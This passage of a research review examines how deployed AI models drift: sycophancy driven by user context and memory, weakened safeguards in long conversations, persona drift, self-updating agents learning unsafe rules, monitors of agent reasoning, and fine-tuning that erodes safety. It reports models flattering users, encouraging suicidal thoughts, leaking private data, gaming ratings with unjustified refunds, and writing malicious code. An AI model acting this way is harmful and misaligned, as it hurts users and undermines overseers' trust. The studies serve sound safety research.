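They also allow for an optional term that draws on a memory of past preferences. The weight λ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. Suppose 0 stands for the old behaviour and 1 for what users now reward, and the loss is the squared distance from 1 plus λ times the squared distance from 0. Training then settles at 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 0 the model changes completely, with λ at 1 it goes halfway, and with λ at 9 it moves only a tenth of the way. A higher λ therefore limits the correction of real mistakes as much as it limits a shift towards flattery.

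The choice of approved version also matters. In the earlier calculation about the man and the drink, the agreeable answer kept spreading because each round penalised departure only from the latest version. If every round had used the original model for comparison, that answer would have stayed at 0.4% of replies, however many rounds followed. But staying close to the original is a disadvantage if it turns out to be wrong or out of date. OpenAI's late-March version of GPT-4o was already too agreeable, so holding a model close to it would have preserved that fault.

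Chen and colleagues distinguish between a model that loses an approved behaviour and one that faces conflicting demands. Most methods address only the first problem. They can help a model keep giving warnings, but they don't determine what it should do when a user wants no warnings and the company's rules require them.

The survey describes as promising a proposal to put safety constraints in parts of the model that later training cannot change, and let feedback alter only small added modules. Users could then influence a chatbot's tone without weakening its safety rules. The company would have to decide in advance which behaviours belong in the fixed part, and some are hard to classify. For example, a warning about one drink is a safety measure, but the man who complains about being lectured may object only to its tone.

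## Does a model take on a user's views without being retrained?

A model's answers can also move toward a user's views without any change to its weights, because its input includes what the user has said before. Grok did this in July 2025 on its developer's instructions, but other chatbots can do it without being told to reflect their users. How far the answers move depends on the model, what the product has stored, and what the user says during the conversation.

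### Advice after two weeks of conversation

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy using real users' conversation histories, whereas many tests ask a model a question without any earlier conversation. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' website to ask OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student sent about 90 queries in one continuous conversation, on subjects from coursework and code to budgeting and stress.

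The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. ChatGPT rewrote each post as a short dilemma that any student might have, ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. If it didn't, the answer counted as agreement sycophancy. The test was lenient, since an answer passed if it hinted at any fault. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

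Each model answered separately with no context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student based on those conversations).

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
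| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user about 75% of the time when given a profile. The profile did not justify such a large increase in leniency, because the disputes had happened to strangers on Reddit, and a student's questions about statistics homework have no bearing on whether a stranger behaved well.

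In three of the models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations, even though the conversations contained the same information and more. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the profile came with instructions telling the model to personalise its answer. If they are right, a company could reduce the problem by rewording a prompt, but the experiment did not test the profile and the instructions separately.

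Some models became more agreeable even when the context had nothing to do with the student. When the researchers filled the context with machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophantic answers rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The results for Llama 4 Scout are less certain than the others because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to leave out. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT EECS news article, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

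Knowing more about a user does not always make a model more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models invented descriptions of users, including their age, job and personality. The models became more emotionally supportive and hedged more. But they were no more likely to clear the user of blame in disputes from the same Reddit forum, and they challenged the user's framing more often on open questions about personal problems.

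The instructions may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, since Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models what to do with the description of the user. But they also used different models and compared pairs of answers instead of counting the answers that found no fault, and these differences may have contributed too. Their results were less reassuring for debates, where a description of the user made the models more open to the user's side.

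### Political explanations

Jain and colleagues also tested for perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint when explaining a subject. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion, taxes and immigration. For each topic, a student saw two explanations from the same model in random order, one written after the model had read the student's conversations and one written without them. The student rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar).

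The conversations alone made no significant difference to these ratings, but ratings were higher when the model could work out the student's politics from them. The researchers had each model guess the student's politics, and the students scored the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy went with a rating 0.20 higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess therefore went with a rating 0.40 or 0.24 higher than no guess, which is a modest difference on a scale from 1 to 4.

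The link between accurate guesses and closer explanations does not prove that one caused the other. Generous raters might have given high marks to both, and the statistical model had no separate term for rater generosity. The ratings also measure how the student perceived an explanation, and nobody independently checked which views it favored.

The small sample limits both halves of the study. The results come from 38 students, of whom 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11 conservative or very conservative. All the histories came from conversations with one model over two weeks, whereas people who have used a chatbot for years have given it far more information. The researchers also built their own memory profiles, because developer interfaces did not give them access to commercial chatbots' memory features. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, shows that a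 profile need not make a model more agreeable, but one model is too few to show that newer models in general have overcome the problem.

### Stated opinions and political labels

A model can learn about a user's politics from the user's opinion or from a description of who the user is. Fu, Meng and colleagues (August 2026) separated the two in an experiment in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. With help from GPT-4.1, they wrote 450 short news items that each contained evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models for an opinion on them.

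Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. "Faith and Flag Conservatives" is one of these groups. In other prompts the user argued for one side without revealing anything about themselves. The remaining prompts contained both kinds of information or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then calculated how far the added information had moved it:

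shift = score with information about the user − score for the same news item without it

They then measured each model's susceptibility as the gap between its shift for right-leaning users and its shift for left-leaning ones. A gap of 0 means the model answered both groups the same way.

Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 when given only a label. When given only an opinion, its gap was −5.2, meaning it leaned away from what the user had argued. Llama 3.3 70B had a larger gap for opinions (10.3) than for labels (4.6). Across the 13 models, those that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (a correlation of −0.76). A company that tested Kimi K2.5 only with stated opinions would conclude that it doesn't flatter users politically, and would miss how strongly it responds to labels.

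Responding to a label involves stereotyping, because the user has not said what they think about the issue and the model has to assume that they hold the group's typical view. If 70% of a group opposes a new environmental rule, a model that treats every member as an opponent will be wrong about the other 30%, and it can't tell from the label whether the user is one of them. Fu and colleagues use the word "stereotype" in this sense, without implying malice.

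The clearest examples come from users whose arguments conflicted with their political labels. When a user labelled as a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Both models gave more weight to the label than to what the user had written.

Slant that comes from a label may also be harder to notice, because a user whose profile merely contains a label has less reason to suspect it than one who has just argued for a policy and might expect a sympathetic reply. The judges found that answers left out one side's facts 9% of the time when the model had no information about the user, 20% when it was given a label and 28% when it was given an opinion.

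These numbers probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The labels came with descriptions of each group's politics, so they revealed much more than a user's age or job would. The prompt also included a request for an opinion and an instruction not to mention the user's group. On a sample of 100 answers, the judges' scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

The researchers also gave five of the models a political character of their own, which could help them resist users' influence. The assigned character changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved them.

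Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for similar effects in ChatGPT itself. They gave it four views typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They used either its memory or custom instructions, a setting in which users describe themselves. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no stored views.

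ChatGPT's suggestions for improving the world included church programmes and secure borders when its custom instructions contained the Republican views, and renewable energy and education for girls when they contained the Democratic views. None of the four statements had mentioned religion, borders or a political party, so ChatGPT had inferred a whole outlook from a few opinions. This inference is milder than the one it would make from a political label. The answers differed much less on factual questions, such as how climate change affects the world.

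The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers collected only one answer to most questions under each condition. They also measured how many words two answers had in common:

overlap = distinct words in both answers ÷ distinct words in either answer

The Republican and Democratic memory accounts had an average overlap of 0.24. The two versions of the Republican persona, one using memory and the other custom instructions, had an overlap of 0.23. By this measure, two accounts with the same politics differed about as much as two with opposite politics, so the finding depends on how the researchers read the answers. Chance also affected the answers, since the same account gave mostly different news stories when the researchers asked again on another day.

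The study also found that ChatGPT saved some of a user's views to memory more readily than others. Once it had stored one of the Democratic persona's views, it saved two more as soon as the researchers stated them. But after 20 messages against diversity programmes and 10 expressing concern about vaccination, it was still replying with counterarguments and had stored neither view. It saved them only when the researchers told it to remember them.

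### When the user argues back

When a chatbot and a person disagree, the chatbot often changes its position more than the person does. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) asked 266 Americans for their views on everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group then read a statement against their view. The others debated GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the opposite side, for at least ten minutes.

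On a five-point scale, the chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points on average, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about the person it was debating. The people who debated it moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, little more than the 0.75 among those who only read a statement. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer mainly because the chatbot had moved. Both the chatbot and the person were most likely to change position after the person told a personal story.

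Jiang and colleagues assigned GPT-4o the side it defended, so part of its movement may have been a return to what it would have said without that assignment. The extra movement with personal information is also small compared with how much the debates varied. However, it agrees with the results of Kelley and Riedl's ten-round debates, in which a Qwen model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent, played by the same model, used invented personal experience instead of general arguments.

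In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers also change when nobody is trying to persuade it. They asked a model a question, had it do something that added text to its context, and then asked the question again. The percentages below are the share of questions whose answers changed.

| Activity between the two questions | Subject | Answers that changed |
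|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of debate with another model | Moral dilemmas and risky requests | 54.7% for GPT-5, 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Ten rounds in which another model tried to persuade it with information | Moral dilemmas and risky requests | 72.7% for GPT-5, 27.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Reading long political texts | Political issues | 27.2% for Grok 4, 6.7% to 18.4% for five other models |
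| Researching a political topic online | Political issues | 1.7% to 10.8% across six models |

The large figures for GPT-5 need careful interpretation because the researchers picked risky requests that one model in a pair had accepted and the other had refused, which left plenty of room for answers to change. A change could also be an improvement, since Claude Sonnet 4 often refused such requests and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that the request might be harmful. The study did not grade the arguments, so its results can't show whether a model simply gave in or had heard a good reason to change its answer.

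The effect of reading is smaller but more relevant to everyday use, because people often give chatbots long documents without meaning to influence them. The models' answers generally moved toward the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the effect. They suggest that the overall framing of a text matters more than the particular facts in it. A user who uploads a book by a conservative thinker and then asks about gun control may therefore get a more conservative answer, even if the book barely mentions guns.

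A model's actions can change along with its stated views. The researchers gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed in 40.0% of cases and its stated answers in 24.9%. Checking only the stated opinions of an agent that can make bookings or edit files could therefore miss much of the change. The researchers took all their measurements immediately after the debates and did not test how long the changes would last.

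### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can weaken a model's safety behaviour as well as change its opinions. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

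The weights stay the same, but that training has less influence on the next answer as the context fills up with other text. The statement did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress on a new set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. This is a good result on a hard test, but OpenAI designed and graded the test itself.

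Since then, OpenAI has also used earlier context to make ChatGPT more careful. A request that looks harmless by itself can mean something different if the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to make this connection. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the system can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and stores them separately from ordinary memory.

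In tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe answers remain. But the results show that a longer history need not make a model less safe.

### The assistant axis

One explanation for these failures is that a model can slip out of the helpful assistant character it learned to play in post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from research programmes that include Anthropic's, looked for this character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights.

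They worked with activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Unlike weights, activations change with every word. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each of them. They also recorded its activations when it answered as itself. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, which they called the assistant axis:

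assistant axis = average activations as itself − average activations in character

A model's position on this axis shows how close it is to its usual assistant character at a given moment. To see how the position changes, the researchers had other models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious.

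Some of the drifting models endorsed whatever the user seemed to believe or want. In one conversation, a simulated user grew convinced that Qwen 3 32B was becoming conscious and said relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. But drift did not always cause harm. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant persona as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers.

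The models seem to have drifted because the messages became more emotional or more probing; the length of the conversation was not the main cause. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. Practical questions could bring the models back. In one test, Qwen had been playing a broker who helps with insider trading. After a series of ordinary questions about investing, it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. A long conversation gives a user more time to reach emotional or probing messages, which may be one reason for the failures OpenAI described.

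Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. In a slightly rearranged form, the rule is:

new activations = old activations + v × max(τ − position, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, with a length of one, and τ is the minimum position along it. If τ is 5 and the model's position falls to 3, the rule adds 2 to bring it back to 5. At 7, the rule adds nothing. The rule therefore doesn't affect the model's answers as long as the model stays close enough to its usual character. The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's average position and applied the rule in several of the model's layers at once.

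In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. It didn't lower the models' overall performance on tests of math, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Before capping, such prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% reduction they would still work roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

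There is less evidence that capping helps in ordinary conversations. The researchers replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, and the capped models responded more cautiously and encouraged users to seek contact with other people. But the replays reused the original user's messages, and a real person would have replied differently to the new answers. The users in the study were also simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable of its time.

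Capping also cannot correct a fault in the usual character itself, such as the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

### When adapting is what the user wants

Much of this adaptation helps the user. A vegetarian doesn't want to say so every time she asks for a recipe, and someone who has just lost a parent may want a gentler tone. Jain and colleagues accept that removing all mirroring could take away personalisation and empathy that users value. They suggest that some mirroring of a user's perspective may help with personal advice but be inappropriate in political discussions.

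This defence is strongest when users have stated a preference about something that is theirs to decide. It doesn't cover a model that guesses someone's opinions from a label, since that person expressed no preference. It also doesn't cover the models that became more agreeable when given machine-written conversations about other subjects, since they were not adapting to anyone.

People also can't want an adaptation they don't know about. When the students saw two political explanations side by side, they rated them differently 48% of the time, but a chatbot user normally sees only one. Participants in the debate experiment did not find the personalised chatbot significantly more sycophantic than the standard one, although it had moved further toward their views on average.

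Clearing the context, including any stored memories, removes the effect, so a mistake introduced through the context is much easier to undo than one trained into the weights. But the user has to suspect a problem first, and clearing the context does not undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

Deleting what a chatbot has stored about a user can also remove information that made its answers better. If the man who is trying to stay sober deletes everything he has told the chatbot about his drinking, it will lack the context that makes a question about one drink serious. OpenAI's safety summaries would not replace that context, because they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

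## Do agents that rewrite their own notes and tools become less careful?

A chatbot's memory mostly holds facts about a person. A self-updating agent also writes down how to do its job, so one bad rule can affect many later tasks. In several experiments, agents became more likely to do harmful things after updating themselves this way, even when they had learned only from harmless work. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose their tests.

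### From feedback to a standing rule

People can already install agents that rewrite their own notes and tools. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes a product that creates skills from experience and improves them as it uses them. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for self-updating agents, reports that Hermes revises its general memory, its memory of the user and a folder of reusable skills after finishing tasks.

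Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, divide the process into two steps. The agent first reflects on a task and the feedback it received, and writes down a lesson. It then stores the lesson in one of three places:

- its standing instructions, which the model reads before every task
- its memory, including its rules for what to keep and when to look it up
- a tool or skill, meaning a program or written procedure that it can use again

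The weights stay the same throughout, unlike when a company retrains a model on conversations.

One of their cases shows how a useful lesson can go wrong. Grok 4.3, acting as the assistant of a fictional woman called Alice Chen, gave itself a permanent instruction to include her complete member ID, group number, employer and provider names whenever it dealt with benefits or insurance. This saves her looking the numbers up for an insurance form. Later, Alice asked for a casual note telling a friend she might be late for dinner. The agent's draft contained her member ID, her bank account number and her balance of $103,825.21.

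The rule does not fully explain the leak. It covered only administrative tasks and did not mention bank accounts, whereas Alice asked the agent to give her friend the "full-context picture", including banking details. But an agent with the same weights and no updates handled the request safely, so the updates seem to have made the agent less likely to question whether a dinner companion needed this information.

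### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these notes in its context. They also tried adding a reminder that the agent should treat the notes as references and decide independently.

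| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Shao and colleagues report that refusals fell by 45%, which is 45.0 percentage points or 45.3% in relative terms. The two figures are close because the agent initially refused nearly every request. Successful harmful requests rose from 1 to 33 out of 160. In another quarter of cases, the agent with notes neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in working malicious code.

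That result came from one agent on one test, and the notes also made the agent's context longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models notes from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three safety tests. On a web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

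To check whether length was responsible, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 37% originally and 51% with notes that it updated as it worked, so the content of the notes mattered. Zhao and colleagues think this is because notes from successful tasks explain how to get things done but not when to stop. For example, a note on lighting a stove becomes dangerous if someone asks a household robot to start a fire.

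Some of the increase reflects competence more than carelessness, because Claude had been safe partly by failing at tasks. In the household tests, the researchers examined cases where Claude became unsafe after reading its notes. In 39% of them, the notes had mainly fixed the format of its output, which let it complete tasks it had previously failed.

Saving examples of refusals as well as successes kept harmful compliance down. However, the agents then also refused more harmless requests.

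Newer models have a related problem. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. In one example, an agent writes a script to check that a service is running and saves a note about it. When a user later asks for the check, the agent follows the note and exposes passwords.

The researchers kept the risky notes the same and surrounded them with up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversations between developers. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as this harmless text grew, and none ever pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, though these are only two and six failures in 20 test workflows.

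Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text diluted the safety instructions and made handling passwords seem routine. The second explanation fits better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that length alone had little effect, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

### How one good rating can become a policy

One honest rating barely affects a model retrained on millions of ratings, but it can immediately change an agent's notes. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested its behaviour every 10. It remained stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

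The researchers also wrote 40 test cases with invented histories of past actions and the feedback they had received. Seven leading models read these histories, and in 71.8% of cases on average, they chose actions that had scored well before but now harmed the user or the company. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had worked with earlier patients. The models never made such choices without the histories. The reminder to treat memories as references lowered the rate to 51.4%.

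Because the researchers designed these histories to mislead the models, the percentages are weak evidence of how often real agents would fail. But in the refund case, the agent came close to seeking approval without any training, because it used a record of what had earned high ratings to decide what to do.

### How much worse do updated agents behave?

Das and colleagues built 48 sequences of tasks for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In each sequence, the agent could update itself during five ordinary tasks. The researchers then switched updating off and gave the agent five tests, all of which it could complete safely. They ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for 720 tests in total.

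The updated agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, while the unchanged agents never did.

The unchanged agents had a perfect record because of how the researchers selected the tests. They started with tests that an unchanged agent had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that the unchanged agent passed and the updated one failed. This method is good for finding what can go wrong, but it can't measure how often that happens.

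A fairer comparison uses every version of every test that the researchers tried. Each type of agent made 3,435 attempts:

| | Unchanged agent safe | Unchanged agent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Updated agent safe** | 2,088 | 242 |
| **Updated agent unsafe** | 514 | 591 |

The updated agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%), about a third more often than the unchanged agents, which failed 833 times (24.3%). The difference is 7.9 percentage points, not 43.9. In 242 cases, the updated agent was safer.

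Even this comparison probably makes updating look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers rewrote tests to make the updated agent fail, and some of the requests pressed for the unsafe behaviour, as Alice's did. Many of the attempts were also variations on the same test, so they provide less independent evidence than 3,435 separate tasks would.

### Lessons that apply too broadly

In most of the examples that Das and colleagues describe, the agent took a lesson that was reasonable for one task and applied it elsewhere. Kimi K2.5, for instance, wrote itself a rule to assume the standard limits on who could approve what whenever a task was marked "approval needed". Later, the user asked it to tell a supplier's coordinator that a record was still awaiting follow-up. Its draft described a contract worth $185,000 a year and stated that internal approvals were complete.

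Failures like this can happen without any change in the agent's values, since the updated agent differed from the unchanged one only in what it had written down. Similarly, an employee who cares about privacy can leak a customer's details by following a badly worded office rule.

Where the agent stored the lesson affected both how often it failed and how easy the failure was to catch. Das and colleagues tested a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning before the answer went out. The monitor first picked out suspicious passages, then had another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, check whether the risk was still part of the agent's plan.

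| Where the agent stored the lesson | Selected tests failed, all three models | Kimi K2.5's harmful answers caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |

The ranking by failure rate does not hold for every model. When updates went into memory, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of the selected tests and Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%.

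Overall, the monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with tools because a dangerous flaw can be in a tool's code while the agent's reasoning looks harmless. For example, GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a trip-planning tool that showed booking references unless the agent turned on an option to hide them. An agent could call such a tool without considering disclosure at all. To catch this, someone would have to inspect the tool or its output.

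The method also needs access to the model's full reasoning. Grok 4.3's reasoning is encrypted, and GPT 5.6 Luna provides only summaries, where the differences between updated and unchanged agents were much less clear.

### Checking lessons before reuse

Agents can also learn bad procedures from malicious users. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with several methods of saving skills. All four ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only their saved skills.

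In one example, a user has the agent create an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and save it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new copy of the project, and the agent sends out the new copy's settings too. This requires the agent to save the unsafe step as a skill, retrieve it and follow it. The agent wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and method, retrieved them in 19, and caused harm in the new session in 15.

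When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. They measured whether agents caused harm during harmless work, so this result can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience made agents less safe in responding to harmful requests. An agent with only harmless experience may be easier to misuse and still rarely cause harm when nobody asks it to.

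Mao and colleagues added a system that removes unsafe steps when an agent writes a skill, and retires skills that later lead to harm. In tests on OpenClaw, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed there also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version that first tested whether a repaired skill still worked, the rate of harm was slightly higher, at 5.3%, but the agent completed 52.0% of tasks.

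*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar tradeoff. Safeguards on self-updates cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The checks were also unreliable, since their result for an update matched its effect on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

Agents can use self-updating to become safer. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) had an agent learn from its own safety failures by editing its instructions and skills, one component at a time. The system kept an edit only if the agent scored better on the same tasks without losing safety or usefulness, and stored each version so that edits could be reversed. With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 29.0% to 83.8%. On a separate test, the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks, 61.9% compared with 59.8%. The method also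 retrained the model's weights, so these gains do not come from better notes alone.

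## How can anyone tell whether a released model has changed?

Anyone who can open an agent's notes can compare today's copy with last month's. Outsiders can't compare the weights of a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, so they have to judge from its answers whether it has changed. This is difficult because the answers vary even when the model stays the same, and because a company can change them by altering the product's instructions or settings without changing the weights.

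### One model name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to strange theories. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages and ran for 20 turns. In one of these messages, the user had slept for two hours and thought that the elevators were reading their mind.

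The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in each message by hand, and through the API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. Two assistants checked each answer for four negative behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four positive ones (pushing back, calming the user, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and added up the ratings, so an answer with one mild and one strong compliment scored 4 for sycophancy.

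| Model and how the researchers reached it | Negative score per answer | Positive score per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

The API tests took place in early October 2025. An earlier project, SpiralBench, had used the same 14 openings in mid-August, also through the API and under the same model name. In August, GPT-5's negative score was about ten times its positive score. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse.

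The direction of this change is more certain than its size. The tenfold ratios come from an automated grader, and no person graded the August conversations. The research assistants' scores for October give a ratio of only 2.6 to 1. The assistants also often disagreed about individual behaviours, and their scores had a correlation of 0.41.

### What could explain the reversal?

A change in the test itself is unlikely to explain the difference in scores, because GPT-4o faced the same simulated user and automated grader, and its scores hardly moved over the same two months. Chance is harder to rule out, because there were only 14 conversations and nobody ran the whole test twice on the same day to see how much the scores vary, but the fluctuation would have to be very large.

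The most likely explanation is a deliberate update. The API name pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October the company began rolling out a version trained to recognise distress, calm conversations down and point people to help, which is close to what the audit counted as positive behaviour. This is the version that did so much better on OpenAI's own mental health test. Kirgis and colleagues leave the update out of their timeline of ChatGPT's changes that year. They also do not give exact test dates, and any tests they ran before 3 October would have reached the older version.

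If the update explains the change, the audit detected a company making its model safer rather than users making it worse. The audit's warning about model names still holds, because a result from August no longer described what people got under the same name in October. Outsiders may not be able to repeat the August test. Developers can choose a fixed, dated version of many OpenAI models, but OpenAI's *chat-latest* page lists none for that name, which now follows ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page describes the older model only as the version "previously used in ChatGPT".

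API tests also may not show how a model behaves on the website. By the audit's scoring, GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as much on the website and behaved better there overall. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. The website may add its own instructions, filters and tools. It also uses the router that OpenAI trains partly on users' preferences, so users could influence ChatGPT through a component that API tests don't reach.

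OpenAI has made other changes to ChatGPT without changing the weights. In January 2026, it gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by editing its system prompt. That month it also shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally lowered a second setting, which it restored on 4 February. Someone who noticed different answers in those weeks could easily have concluded that OpenAI had retrained the model.

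### When customers retrain a model

Businesses also change released models by fine-tuning them on their own examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got the worst rating.

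| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
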